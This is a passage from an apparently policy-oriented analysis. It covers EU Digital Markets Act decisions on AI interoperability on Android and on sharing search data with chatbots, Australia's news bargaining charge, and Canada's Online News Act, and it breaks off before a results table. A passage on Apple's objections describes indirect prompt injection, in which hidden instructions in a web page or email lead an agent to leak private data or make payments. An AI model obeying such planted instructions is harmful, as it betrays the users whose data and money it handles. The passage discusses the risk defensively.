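The Digital Markets Act requires more than letting rivals in. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must let other companies use the features of its operating system as effectively as its own services do, free of charge. On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified what this means for AI on Android, which about 60% of mobile users in Europe use. Such a decision is binding but does not find that Google broke the law, so it carries no fine (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, press release, 2026). Fines can follow in separate proceedings. A week later the Commission fined Google €890 million in total for breaching other parts of the Act, in Search and in its app store.

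The decision covers 11 features in four groups, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* calls invocation, context, actions and resources. Suppose someone washing up wants to move Thursday's dentist appointment and prefers Claude to Gemini. The phone has to listen for Claude's wake word with its screen off. Claude then has to find the appointment, perhaps in data that the calendar app keeps on the phone. To change it, Claude may have to open the dentist's app in a hidden window and press its buttons. Claude also needs enough memory and processing power to keep working while the user does something else. If Google blocked any of these steps, the user would probably go back to Gemini.

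At present Google reserves many of these functions for its own services. Under the decision it must open them to rivals on all Android phones, including those from Samsung and other manufacturers, and it can't require users to make a rival their default assistant first. Google must also give rivals equal access to the small AI models it installs on phones and let them run their own. If Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must offer that function to others at the same time. Users choose which assistants may use which features.

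Google must have most of this working by 1 August 2027, and has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. These are long deadlines in AI, and Gemini will have the advantage until then. In a working paper published the same month as the decision, Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, judged that the proposed measures, if properly enforced, would be a first step in stopping Google from monopolising AI services as it had monopolised search.

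### Search data for chatbots

The Commission's other July decision concerns Article 6(11), which requires Google to share anonymised data about what people search for, what results they see and what they click on. Search engines improve by learning from these records, and Google has far more of them than anyone else.

Google had offered such data since 2024, but it included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. According to PPC Land, this and a similar threshold removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. A search for the maternity ward in a particular small town would probably have been excluded, although small search engines most need help with rare queries. A full European dataset cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million a quarter. Google found one buyer, which had taken only a small sample.

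Chatbot companies could not buy Google's search data. Google argued that a chatbot is a virtual assistant and not a search engine, partly because people don't use it to find a particular website. The Commission replied that the law defines a search engine by what it does. When a chatbot grounds an answer in web pages, its search component crawls, indexes and ranks pages as any search engine does. The Commission concluded that chatbots offering search can receive the data, and its decision names ChatGPT, Claude and France's Mistral Vibe as competitors that Google's search data puts at a disadvantage. Anthropic could therefore benefit from regulation of Google's gateway, though it has none of its own for competition authorities to regulate.

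PPC Land describes terms that are fairly generous on price and strict about use. Google may charge its costs plus a limited return, with no additional margin for small and medium-sized companies. Applicants need an average of at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and either two years of running a search engine there or, if they are newer, more than €50 million in capital. They can use the data to improve grounding but not to train general-purpose models. The dataset contains web addresses and clicks but not the articles themselves, so a chatbot company that used it to learn which newspaper's coverage of hospital closures people read would still have to fetch the page lawfully.

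Sharing is due to start in January 2027. Google says that it would expose Europeans' private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation. It had some evidence of this for the April draft, and told a Politico newsletter that its security team had linked queries to named people in less than two hours. The Commission then ordered outside testing and revised the method. The final rules leave out precise times, exact locations, and long or unusual queries that could identify someone, and they require independent audits of recipients. These changes are sensible, but it won't be clear how well the anonymisation works until more people have tried to break it. Google's conduct in the consultation did not help its credibility, as the Commission found that it had contacted more than 60 third parties, and Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents to take part.

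Google may also refuse applicants on security grounds, including control by a country that poses a serious cyber security risk, for instance because its laws make companies report software vulnerabilities to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has such a law, so Google could probably turn down Chinese chatbot companies.

### Security as a reason to refuse

A dominant company can defend a refusal under Article 102 by showing an objective reason for it. Meta argued that the assistants strained its systems. The Commission rejected this, and Ribera said that Meta had offered "no convincing justification". WhatsApp had carried the assistants until January 2026, and Meta was willing to carry them again for a fee, which suggests that its systems could handle the load. Meta's argument was more about strain on its systems than about danger to users, so the case is weak evidence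 of how the Commission would treat a safety concern.

Android raises the question of when a gatekeeper can limit access to protect its operating system. Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the system's integrity, provided that it duly justifies them. The Commission read this clause narrowly in a March 2025 decision about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) reports the Commission's reasoning that legislators had considered letting gatekeepers invoke cyber security and data protection more generally, but had decided on integrity alone. Apple could not choose which companies deserved access, or exclude them just because it didn't trust them, since such trust is subjective and nobody outside Apple could check it.

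Apple, which is subject to the same article, criticized a similar approach in the April 2026 draft for Android. Apple (2026) warned about indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads and then obeys. An assistant that can read messages and operate other apps could then send private data to a stranger or make an unwanted payment. Apple argued that the draft left users with little protection except consent screens, and gave Google no way to exclude a company it knew was misusing its models.

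The point about consent is strong because a user who lets an assistant read their email has agreed to trust the assistant, but cannot refuse an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in a message. The attack is real even though Apple has a commercial interest in keeping its own system closed. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, added that deep access conflicts with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which calls for giving software no more access than it needs.

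The Commission partly gave way in its final decision, which lets Google require certification for five sensitive features, including those that let an assistant operate other apps, change system settings and search the data that apps store on the phone. Google can require that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and that its developer keep up with newly discovered vulnerabilities. It can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence that the assistant could cause serious and immediate harm to users. The Commission also notes that the Cyber Resilience Act and data protection law continue to apply.

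This addresses much of the concern about assistants that take actions, but less of the concern about assistants that listen. Continuous input from the microphone, camera and screen is one of the 11 features but not one of the five, so rivals get it on the same consent conditions as Google. Google could still try to justify a specific protection under the integrity clause, but it would bear the burden of proof.

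Google nonetheless protested on the day of the decision, in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, that outside apps would get powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers now provide. This objection overlooks the certification scheme. The more serious criticism is that the scheme leaves Google too much control. Wolters Kluwer points out that the five features are the ones that matter most to a competing assistant, and that Google will write the criteria, approve any outside certifiers and choose the body that hears appeals. A standard like "adequately hardened" is also difficult to test, because nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent fully resistant to prompt injection, and a strict enough examiner could fail every applicant.

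As safeguards, the criteria must be objective and non-discriminatory and can't include commercial conditions, and Google must decide on each application within four weeks. Putting Gemini through the same examination would be a useful further check, since it faces the same attacks and already has the access. Outsiders will have trouble checking the rest, because the Commission dropped its plan to publish most of Google's progress reports as they came in.

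Apple suggested a different design, in which rival assistants would send requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system, which would check them and carry them out. That might well be safer, because a single well-defended component would handle every sensitive action, but it would also let the gatekeeper decide what a competitor's assistant may do on each request. Under the Commission's scheme, Google instead assesses assistants when they seek access. Google has to publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, which will show whether certification is a security test or a way to keep competitors out.

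## Australia: from the News Media Bargaining Code to the News Bargaining Incentive

French publishers had a right to payment but no way to make Google pay. Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of March 2021 let the government expose a platform to binding arbitration over how much it paid publishers. No minister has used that power. Google and Meta signed deals with publishers to avoid it. After Meta stopped signing them, Parliament passed a second law, the News Bargaining Incentive, which charges the largest platforms 2.75% of their Australian digital advertising revenue, less an allowance for what they pay publishers. The law took effect on 27 August 2026. It covers Google and Meta because of their search engine and social networks, and it probably leaves out ChatGPT and Claude.

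### What the Code threatened

The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Act* (2021) imposes no obligations on a company until the minister designates it and one or more of its services. The minister must first give 30 days' notice and consider whether the company has much more bargaining power than Australian news businesses and whether it has already contributed significantly to the news industry through deals.

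Once a platform is designated, any registered news business can demand talks with it. To register, a publisher must mainly produce public-interest news for Australians, follow professional standards and normally earn more than A$150,000 a year. Both sides must negotiate in good faith. If they have not agreed after three months, they go to mediation for two months, or four if both want more time. The publisher can then start arbitration over the price.

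The code uses final-offer arbitration. Each side names a lump sum for two years of news and can't change it afterwards. The panel, normally three people, must accept one of the two offers without changing it. It weighs what the news is worth to the platform, what the platform's traffic is worth to the publisher, each side's costs, and whether the payment would be an undue burden on the platform.

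Suppose a newspaper group asks for A$3 million, the platform offers A$1 million, and the panel thinks A$1.8 million would be fair. The platform's offer is closer, so the platform wins. If the group had asked for A$2.4 million, it would have won. An arbitrator who could choose any figure might split the difference, which rewards extreme demands. Because this panel picks one of the two offers, each side does better by moving towards the figure it expects the panel to think fair, and this may bring the offers close enough for a settlement. The panel can adjust an offer only if it thinks both would be highly likely to do serious damage to Australian news or consumers.

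A designated platform also has to meet minimum standards of conduct, whether or not any publisher asks for money. It must give registered publishers 14 days' notice of any algorithm change that is mainly intended to alter how it distributes content and is likely to affect traffic to news sites significantly. If the change is urgent and in the public interest, the platform can give notice up to 48 hours afterwards. It must explain what kinds of data about readers it shares with publishers, though it doesn't have to hand over the data itself. It must also publish a proposal for recognising original reporting.

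A designated company also may not treat publishers differently in crawling, indexing or distributing their news because they registered or asked for payment. This standard covers all of the company's digital services, not just the designated one, so if Google had been designated, it could not have used Gemini to punish a publisher for bargaining over Search.

### Deals without designation

In February 2021, while the Code was still before Parliament, Facebook blocked news in Australia for roughly a week. According to the News Media Coalition's *Australia leads in forcing big tech to help fund the news sector* (2026), Facebook restored news after the government agreed to amendments. These added the notice period and required the minister to consider a company's existing deals, so the minister would have little reason to designate a platform under the Code if it voluntarily paid enough publishers.

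The Australian Treasury's consultation paper *News Bargaining Incentive* (2025) counts more than 30 agreements that Google and Meta made with news publishers in the first year of the News Media Bargaining Code, 13 of them by Meta. Press reports put the agreements' combined value at A$200–250 million a year, of which Meta paid about A$70 million. The Treasury could not verify these figures because the contracts contain strict non-disclosure clauses. Its 2022 review nevertheless concluded that the companies would very probably not have made the deals without the Code. In The Guardian, Rod Sims, who chaired Australia's competition regulator when it designed the Code, put the total paid at around A$1 billion and called the law "extremely successful".

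That seems fair for the years when both Google and Meta preferred paying to being designated. But the deals ran for three or five years, and in March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals. The government could have designated Meta, but the Code applies only to a service that makes news available, so Meta could have avoided it by removing news from Facebook and Instagram, as it had done in Canada in 2023. Publishers would then have had nothing to bargain over, and small publishers that depend on Facebook for readers would have lost those readers as well as the money. Google would have been the only company still paying, and would have had an obvious reason to question why it should.

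### The charge and the deals that cancel it

The government announced the News Bargaining Incentive on 12 December 2024 to stop platforms from avoiding payment by removing news. A platform now owes the charge whether or not it shows news.

The Act sets the rate at 2.75%, but reports of it differ because the government changed it twice. The April 2026 draft set it at 2.25% of all Australian revenue. The bill introduced on 13 August applied 2.5% to digital advertising revenue alone, and a government amendment raised this to 2.75% on 20 August, the day the bill passed, according to *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), a paper by the CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. Some news stories from that day still gave 2.5%, such as Stan (2026), *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*.

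The Treasury estimated that the deals made under the Code were worth about 1.5% of the platforms' Australian revenue. It wanted each dollar spent on deals to cancel A$1.50 of the charge, so that making deals would be clearly cheaper than paying it. It therefore multiplied 1.5% by 1.5 to get the original rate of 2.25%.

KPMG's *Australia* (2026) sets out the rules as enacted. A corporate group is liable for the charge if it runs a social media service with more than 5 million monthly Australian users, or a search service with more than 10 million, and earns more than A$250 million a year from digital advertising on those services in Australia. The charge is calculated on advertising revenue from two years earlier, so a platform knows its bill before it negotiates. A payment to a large news group counts toward the offset at 150% of its value, and a payment to a small or medium one, broadly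 with turnover below A$50 million, at 200%. The platform gets no offset unless it has deals with at least eight news groups, and no single group can account for more than 25% of the charge.

A platform with A$1 billion of relevant revenue would face a charge of A$27.5 million. If it agreed to pay three large groups A$4 million each and five small ones A$950,000 each, the large deals would count for A$18 million and the small ones for A$9.5 million, together exactly offsetting the charge.

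| | Paid to publishers | Offset | Charge still due | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deals | 0 | 0 | A$27.5m | A$27.5m |
| Eight deals | A$16.75m | A$27.5m | 0 | A$16.75m |
| The same, but one small deal falls through | A$15.8m | 0 | A$27.5m | A$43.3m |

Making deals with publishers saves the platform A$10.75 million before tax. The saving after tax is larger because the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) will not let companies deduct the charge from their taxable profits, whereas payments to publishers are normally deductible. At Australia's 30% company tax rate, the eight deals would cost about A$11.7 million after tax, or A$15.8 million less than the charge. The last row shows how much depends on the eighth deal. A small publisher that knew it was the eighth could demand a large payment, so a sensible platform will sign a ninth and a tenth.

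The minimum of eight deals does less to spread the money around. Paying four large groups about A$4.6 million each would cancel the whole charge, and neither KPMG nor the law firm JWS mentions a minimum size for the other four deals. The Centre for Media Transition (2026) at the University of Technology Sydney had warned about this when the draft required only four deals, compared with the 30 to 40 businesses that had deals under the Code. Eight is still far fewer than the "virtually all publishers" that Sims says the Code reached. The double value of payments to small publishers should help somewhat.

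The charge platforms pay goes to the news industry through a separate fund. According to Julie Eisenberg, writing for UTS (2026), 10% goes to the newswire Australian Associated Press and to grants for very small publishers. Registered publishers share the rest according to how many people they employ to report and edit news, with a 20% bonus for those at smaller, regional or community outlets. Presenters and opinion writers don't count toward this number. Publishers can collect from both this fund and their own deals with platforms.

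The first charges are likely to be large. The scheme applies from the 2025-26 financial year, and according to the Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament*, deals count for a platform's reporting period only if they are finalised before that period ends. Alphabet and Meta keep calendar-year accounts, so their first period seems to have ended in December 2025, eight months before the law passed. Meta had stopped making deals, so it has probably lost the chance to offset much of that year's charge. Both companies have until 31 December 2026 to finalise deals for the second period.

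### Testing AI services against the definition

The law has no separate category for AI, so it covers an AI service only if the service counts as search or social media. According to JWS's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), a search service must be an internet search engine that searches the web broadly and does not solely or primarily use large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. A search engine that uses such a model only to summarise or interpret its results still counts.

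Google Search clearly meets this definition, and adding AI Overviews does not change that. If an advertisement appears beside an AI Overview, Google's revenue from it belongs in the base. AI Mode is less certain, because it answers in conversation and a model produces most of what users see. Google could therefore argue that it is a separate service that primarily uses a language model. AI Mode is probably better read as part of Google Search, since people reach it there and it runs searches to find its answers. If Google won the argument, the base would shrink as people moved from ordinary results to AI Mode. The Act's anti-avoidance rules would not obviously prevent this, because they target schemes whose main purpose or effect is to reduce the charge. The separate Gemini app is in much the same position as ChatGPT.

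ChatGPT is probably outside the law. JWS describes an exclusion for services that primarily use a language model, which seems to fit ChatGPT because its model uses web search as a tool for only some questions. KPMG describes the exclusion more narrowly, as covering services that generate answers "without conducting an underlying internet search". ChatGPT often does search the web, so on that description the law might apply to it. But the law would apply only if OpenAI also earned more than A$250 million a year from advertising on the service in Australia, and most of its revenue comes from subscriptions and business customers.

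Claude more clearly falls outside the incentive. It also primarily uses a language model, and Anthropic earns its revenue from subscriptions and access to its models, not advertising. Anthropic would owe nothing under the incentive, however many Australians used Claude for news.

Meta will pay because of Facebook and Instagram, and the charge would be the same whether it had trained Meta AI on every Australian newspaper or on none. Google's charge doesn't depend on its AI's use of news either, so the law gives neither company any reason to change how its AI uses the news.

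Deals might still cover AI. A platform can offset payments against the charge if they support news production or if it makes them in connection with showing a publisher's news online. A licence to use articles in AI Overviews would fit the second description fairly well. A licence for training alone would not, because training doesn't display the news, though a platform could try to present the money as support for journalism.

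The older Code, which is still law, is more flexible. The minister can designate any service that a company operates, not only search engines and social networks. The Code's duties apply to services that make news available, whether by reproducing it, quoting an extract or linking to it. ChatGPT and Claude arguably do this when they search the web and link to a newspaper. A minister who wanted AI developers to bargain could therefore start with the 2021 law. However, the publishers would first have to show a serious imbalance of bargaining power, and an assistant can stop linking to Australian news much more easily than Google Search can.

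### Why the government left chatbots out

The Local and Independent News Association, whose members include Crikey and The Conversation, told the government early on that the scheme should cover companies such as OpenAI because language models increasingly shape how Australians get their news, MLex reported. Google, which rejected the need for any charge, also complained that the scheme left OpenAI out. Google was asking not to be singled out, while the publishers wanted another company to pay them, but both had noticed that people now ask chatbots questions they used to type into a search engine.

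The government's main answer was that it would deal with AI separately. Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, said on 3 August that ministers had "consciously separated this mechanism from AI" (Australian Government, *Press conference, Canberra*). The charge concerns platforms that share news in its existing form. A separate process, led by the attorney-general, is looking at copyright and at systems that use news to produce something new. In an interview recorded the same day, Mulino said that process would look at protecting creative producers (Treasury Ministers, *Interview with Melissa Clarke, AM, ABC Radio National*, 2026). The process had not produced a law by the time the charge took effect.

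This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but the line is hard to draw in Google Search. An AI Overview uses news to produce something new, and its revenue counts toward the base for the charge, while revenue from a ChatGPT answer that links to the same newspapers does not.

The government gave another reason in a reply to the radio station 2GB about Microsoft, which appears in the same file as the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Assistant Treasurer Daniel Mulino on RN Breakfast* (2026). It said the scheme needed a narrow scope because it was for "unavoidable trading partners" with much more bargaining power than publishers. This is a better argument for leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic, because a newspaper can block their crawlers without losing its place in search results. But the exclusion for language models does not depend on bargaining power. A chatbot would still fall outside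 the definition if most Australians found the news through it and publishers could hardly avoid it. According to JWS, ministers can make rules under the Act that add exceptions or raise user thresholds, but not rules that add new kinds of service. Parliament would have to amend the law to cover chatbots.

It might do so. In the same reply, the government defended leaving out LinkedIn, arguing that a professional networking site lacked Facebook's market power over publishers. By August it had dropped the exemption, having decided that people shared a good deal of news on LinkedIn. The new definition does not name LinkedIn, and Mulino was unsure whether the site's advertising revenue had reached A$250 million.

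### Payment for news, or a tax?

The platforms' best argument is that a company owes the charge even if it carries no news. CCIA takes this as proof that the charge has no meaningful connection to any benefit from news. This objection has some force against ministers' frequent description of the scheme as payment for using journalism. In May, the EU Court of Justice similarly held, in a case about Italy's scheme, that a service that doesn't use press articles owes no payment for them.

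Australia can avoid that limit because it imposed a tax rather than creating a right over articles. The Treasury argues in its consultation paper that news benefits even people who never read it, that advertising used to pay for it, and that the companies now collecting the advertising money should contribute. This rationale suits a tax because it applies even if Facebook shows no headlines.

The two rationales have opposite consequences for AI. If the charge is payment for using news, a chatbot that summarises news should pay it and a social network that has removed news should not. If it is a tax on the advertising that once paid for journalism, Meta should pay whether or not it shows news, and Claude, which sells no advertising, should not. The law mostly follows the second rationale. That makes excluding chatbots easier to defend than ministers made it sound, but publishers cannot expect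 the charge to replace income they lose to AI answers unless advertising moves with readers to services that the definition covers.

Other objections concerned the amount. Michael Miller of News Corp said that moving from total revenue to advertising revenue gutted the incentive. Mulino replied that the higher rate kept the overall sum the same, and the government then raised the rate again, to 2.5%. At that rate, ministers expected publishers to get A$200–250 million a year if the platforms made deals and A$350–400 million if they didn't. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so the final version costs it more than the April draft would have. Google also sells phones, apps and cloud computing, but revenue from those no longer counts.

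The scheme is awkward because, as the gap between those two estimates shows, publishers as a group would get more if the platforms refused to deal. The government still says it wants the charge to raise nothing. The Centre for Media Transition had argued for a simpler tax with fair distribution and no deals, and Eisenberg thinks objections from Washington influenced the government's choice. In *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*, Constantin (2026) reported Meta's claim that the charge breaches Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, which the government denies.

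Eisenberg's main criticism is that power "hasn't really shifted". Under the Code, Google and Meta chose which publishers to pay. They can still do so, within the limits on numbers and shares, and they can also pay the tax office. A publisher can no longer lose everything because a platform walks away, which is an improvement, but it has no new way to make any particular platform negotiate.

### What publishers no longer learn

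The News Bargaining Incentive has no equivalent of the Code's conduct standards. A platform that pays the charge, or cancels it by making deals, does not have to notify publishers of algorithm changes, explain its data to them or propose how to credit original reporting.

In August 2026, publishers lost the prospect of benefiting from the code's standards, which had never applied because no platform had been designated. While designation was the government's only tool, a breakdown in the deals could have led to the standards as well as to arbitration. Now it leads to a charge on the platform. The minister could still designate a platform, but has to consider its deals first, and the new law encourages platforms to make just enough deals to avoid both the charge and designation.

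The rule on algorithms would have been the most useful one for AI. When a search engine starts to answer questions above the links, it changes how it distributes content, and publishers say they lose readers. If the Code had applied to Google, the company would probably have had to warn registered publishers 14 days before bringing AI Overviews to Australia and describe the likely effect on their traffic. Google could have argued that its dominant purpose was to help users, not to redistribute content, or relied on the Code's protection for trade secrets. Even so, advance warning with an estimate of the effects would still have been more than publishers get in Britain, where the CMA mainly requires Google to report clicks after the event.

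The new law puts most of its disclosure duties on publishers and the government. Publishers that take money from the fund must prove how many editorial staff they employ, say that they plan to keep them, and report in detail, with a penalty of up to A$43,680 for failing to. Platforms file a return with the tax commissioner, even if they owe nothing. The communications department will publish how much money the fund holds before each year's applications, and its annual report will go to Parliament. From these, outsiders can tell roughly how much of the charge platforms avoided by making deals, but not necessarily who got those deals or on what terms.

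In its 2025 paper, the Treasury accepted that the public had a legitimate interest in knowing which publishers had deals and the deals' total value, and suggested regular reports of both. It also worried that disclosure would affect other negotiations. A University of Sydney *Submission to the News Bargaining Incentive* called for stronger reporting on how much publishers received and how they spent it. If a deal made to offset the charge also licenses articles for AI, its terms will probably be as secret as those of the 2021 contracts, and a publisher without a deal will be unable to find out how much Google or Meta values the same permission.

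## Canada: the Online News Act and the AI companies it leaves out

Canada's Online News Act is a bargaining code like the one Australia had before it began charging the largest platforms whether or not they carry news. A platform can escape the Canadian law by dropping news, as Meta has done since August 2023. Google still carries news and pays about C$100 million a year for an exemption. ChatGPT and Claude appear to fall outside the law, mostly because of one clause in its regulations that the cabinet could change without going back to Parliament.

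### How the Act works

The Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-18* (2023), which became the Online News Act, covers "digital news intermediaries". These are online communications platforms, "including a search engine or social media service", that make news available to people in Canada, except services mainly for private messaging. A platform makes news available if it reproduces any portion of it or facilitates access to it "by any means", such as indexing or ranking, so a bare link is enough.

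The Act applies only if the platform's operator has significantly more bargaining power than news businesses. In Australia a minister makes that judgement. The Government of Canada's *Online News Act Application and Exemption Regulations* (2023) set numerical criteria instead. The operator must have had more than C$1 billion in revenue the year before, and the platform must be a search engine or social media service with at least 20 million monthly users in Canada, about half the population. A company that meets these criteria must notify the regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), within 180 days. OBJ, an Ottawa business news site, reported that only Google and Facebook met the criteria and that officials thought Microsoft's Bing came closest after them.

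Any eligible news business, alone or in a group, can then require the platform to bargain. The two sides negotiate for 90 days and, if they don't agree, go to mediation for another 120. Either can then ask for final-offer arbitration, which takes up to 45 days and deals only with money. Copyright exceptions don't limit the bargaining, so a publisher can ask to be paid even for uses that copyright law allows for free.

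A platform can avoid compulsory bargaining by signing voluntary agreements and asking the CRTC for an exemption of up to five years. The CRTC must be satisfied that the agreements provide fair compensation, protect editorial independence, and benefit a wide range of outlets, including local, Indigenous and minority-language ones.

### What Google pays

A week after the Act passed in June 2023, Google announced that it would remove Canadian news links from Search once the law took effect. The draft regulations set a formula for the payments that would earn an exemption. Google objected that the formula had a minimum but no maximum, which exposed it to unlimited liability. Several news organisations shared this concern because they feared losing Google. According to its explanation in Canada Gazette's *Online News Act Application and Exemption Regulations* (2024), the government dropped the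 formula and let the largest search engine qualify by paying C$100 million a year, indexed to inflation. Because Google had complained of a "link tax", the government also clarified that agreements with news organisations need not include payment for merely linking to news.

The law was meant to make platforms bargain with publishers, but the government ended up fixing the price in response to Google's objections. Because Google is exempt and Meta refuses to take part, no platform has had to go through the law's arbitration process.

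The CRTC (2024) granted Google Search a five-year exemption under the Online News Act, starting 28 October 2024. Google's payments go to the Canadian Journalism Collective, a non-profit that distributes them to news businesses. According to Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), an April briefing for the minister, the Collective paid out more than C$96 million to 459 news businesses in the first year, an average of about C$210,000 each. In January 2026, Google paid C$102 million for the second year. Each business's share depends on how many people it employs to produce original news. The public broadcaster CBC can receive at most 7% of the money and other broadcasters at most 30%, which leaves at least 63% for newspapers and news websites.

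Google's payments are a substantial and fairly predictable subsidy, but they have no connection to AI. Google would pay the same whether AI Overviews, which it launched in Canada in 2024, used every Canadian article or none. Because the exemption covers Google Search as a whole, publishers probably can't make Google bargain over AI Overviews before October 2029.

### Whether Meta's block still stands

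Meta's block was still in force in early December 2026, although some news gets through. Reports conflict partly because Meta has been predicting its end. On 5 November, Shankar (2026), in *News 'very likely' coming back to Meta platforms in Canada*, quoted Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in the country, who hoped that trade talks with the United States would resolve the matter. Two weeks later, The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) covered a Politico story that the government and Meta had nearly reached a deal before those talks collapsed in August. Meta would have stopped blocking news, pursued commercial deals with publishers and funded two jobs at the Collective, in return for an exemption. Culture minister Marc Miller would not discuss it.

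howardalaw (2026), in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, a post on a Canadian media policy blog, expects that Meta would pay nothing under the Act and would instead license articles for its AI from publishers it picked itself. Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter from a trade union to Miller on 2 December, urged the government to reject any deal worth less than Google's C$100 million a year. The letter also mentions that news "continues to find its way" onto Meta's platforms. howardalaw is more specific, saying that Meta lets minor outlets post stories from the Canadian Press news agency every day.

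These leaks matter legally because the Act sets no minimum amount of news for a platform to be covered. A group of local independent television stations has asked the CRTC to make Meta bargain over news that has appeared on Facebook and Instagram since the Act came into force. Meta had told the group that the Act does not apply to it, and did not respond to the application, which had been pending for 290 days by late November. If the stations win, a platform will have to block almost all news to avoid being covered by the Act.

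The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Journalism is Turned Off* reports that the block cut national news outlets' engagement on Facebook by about 64% and local outlets' by about 85%. Almost half of local outlets stopped posting there within four months. Yet six months into the block, about a third of Canadians still said they used Facebook or Instagram for political and current affairs information, and engagement with political pages and groups had not changed. People apparently kept discussing politics there with less reporting to draw on.

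These figures measure activity on Facebook, not total readership or income, and some readers moved elsewhere. Geist (2026), a law professor and critic of the Act, notes that TikTok and YouTube became important news sources for young Canadians after the block. Unifor's figure of 142 local outlets closed in five years does not measure the block's effect, because the period starts about two years before the block.

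The block also doesn't stop Meta from training on Canadian articles, because it affects only what users see. In October 2026, some people suggested that Meta's new terms of service could let it scrape websites linked to business accounts for AI training. Meta revised the terms and said they did not change how it uses crawlers, but broadcasters still wanted an explanation, according to *Canadian news publishers worried about Meta’s new terms of service* (Karadeglija, 2026).

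### Testing a chatbot against the definition

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT what caused Calgary's water crisis in June 2024. A large water main had broken, and Canadian news outlets covered it heavily. Whether the Act applies to OpenAI depends on what kind of service ChatGPT is, how it produced the answer, and how many Canadians use it.

ChatGPT is probably an online communications platform. The Act doesn't define the term, but it describes these platforms as "including" search engines and social networks, which suggests that those are only examples. The Act excludes messaging services that people use to write to each other, but that exclusion doesn't obviously fit a chatbot.

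If ChatGPT answers from its training alone, it probably doesn't make news available under the Act, which defines news content as content that reports on, investigates or explains current events. A newly written sentence about an event doesn't reproduce any part of a news report or lead the reader to one. A publisher might have a case if the model repeated a passage it had memorised.

ChatGPT, however, facilitates access to news when it searches the web and links to a CBC story. Hathout, writing in the trade publication Cartt (*ISED inquired about ‘opt-out mechanism’ for AI-generated news summaries on tech platforms*), asked the CRTC whether the Act already applied to AI companies' bots. The CRTC replied only that the law defines making news available "broadly". This is not a ruling, but it is consistent with the wording.

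In *AI News Audit*, a policy memo from McGill University, Owen and Bridgman (2026) argue that the Act was built around companies that index and display news and so does not capture those that "absorb and synthesize it". This seems right about training, but it is too sweeping for a chatbot with web search, which also finds articles and links to them.

The main obstacle to applying the Act to AI companies is that its regulations cover only search engines and social media services. ChatGPT isn't a social network, but the regulations don't define "search engine." The European Commission decided in July that chatbots offering web search can count as search engines under the Digital Markets Act, and the CRTC could reason the same way. Even then, the Act would cover ChatGPT only if it had 20 million monthly visitors in Canada, presumably counting only those who use its search feature. OpenAI would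 first assess for itself whether it qualifies, because the Act relies on companies to come forward, though the CRTC can demand information to check. Claude would presumably have far too few users to qualify.

The cabinet could remove this obstacle by adding AI assistants to the regulations, a power that Australian ministers lack under the new charge. The change would cover chatbots that retrieve and link to news, but not the use of news to train models, because the bargaining process covers only "making available". Parliament would have to amend the Act to cover training. In January 2026, the minister's spokesperson said the government had "no intention" of changing the Act or its regulations, according to Osman and Patriquin (2026).

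The Act may be a bigger problem for Meta's AI than for OpenAI's. Facebook already meets the Act's size threshold for social media services. If Meta AI summarised Canadian news inside Facebook and linked to the articles, Facebook would arguably be making news available again, and Meta would have to bargain. OpenAI can give the same answer in its own app without that risk. This may be why Meta, according to Canadian Heritage, wants an exemption and "legal clarity" about news in its AI products before it signs licences with Canadian publishers.

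### What chatbots know of Canadian journalism

Bridgman and Owen (2026), two researchers at McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, tested models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic in February 2026. *AI News Audit*, the technical report behind the memo, reports one experiment on training and another on grounding.

The training experiment used 2,267 major Canadian news stories from January 2024 to February 2026, about two thirds in English and the rest in French. The researchers turned the headlines into ordinary questions and put them to a cheap model and a flagship model from each company with web search turned off, which produced 18,134 answers. Stories published after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, served as a control because the model could not have seen them.

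The models showed at least partial knowledge in 74% of answers about stories from before the cutoff, and 92% of those answers cited no source. Accuracy for later stories fell to 11% for the cheap models and 7% for the flagships, which is good evidence that the knowledge of earlier stories came from training. The widely quoted figure of 82% without a source covers all answers about pre-cutoff stories, including those that showed no knowledge of the story.

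The cheap models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each showed knowledge of about 90% of the earlier stories, compared with 32% for Claude, which tended to decline to answer when unsure. Some of the others' apparent knowledge was made up. For example, when ChatGPT's cheap model was asked about the Calgary crisis, which happened after its cutoff, it described flash flooding that had overwhelmed the storm drains.

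The experiment can't show whose work the models learned from. Bridgman and Owen acknowledge that wire services, Wikipedia and other public texts cover the same events. They also chose each day's most widely covered national stories, which are the most likely to appear elsewhere. A test of stories that only one newspaper had reported would have been much more useful to a publisher seeking payment.

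In the second experiment, the researchers used the cheap models with web search turned on. They asked about 140 articles that seven outlets had published that month, varying how directly the question referred to the article and whether it asked for citations. The first two columns below show the results for a general question about the topic with no request for citations. The last column shows the results when the user named the outlet and asked for citations.

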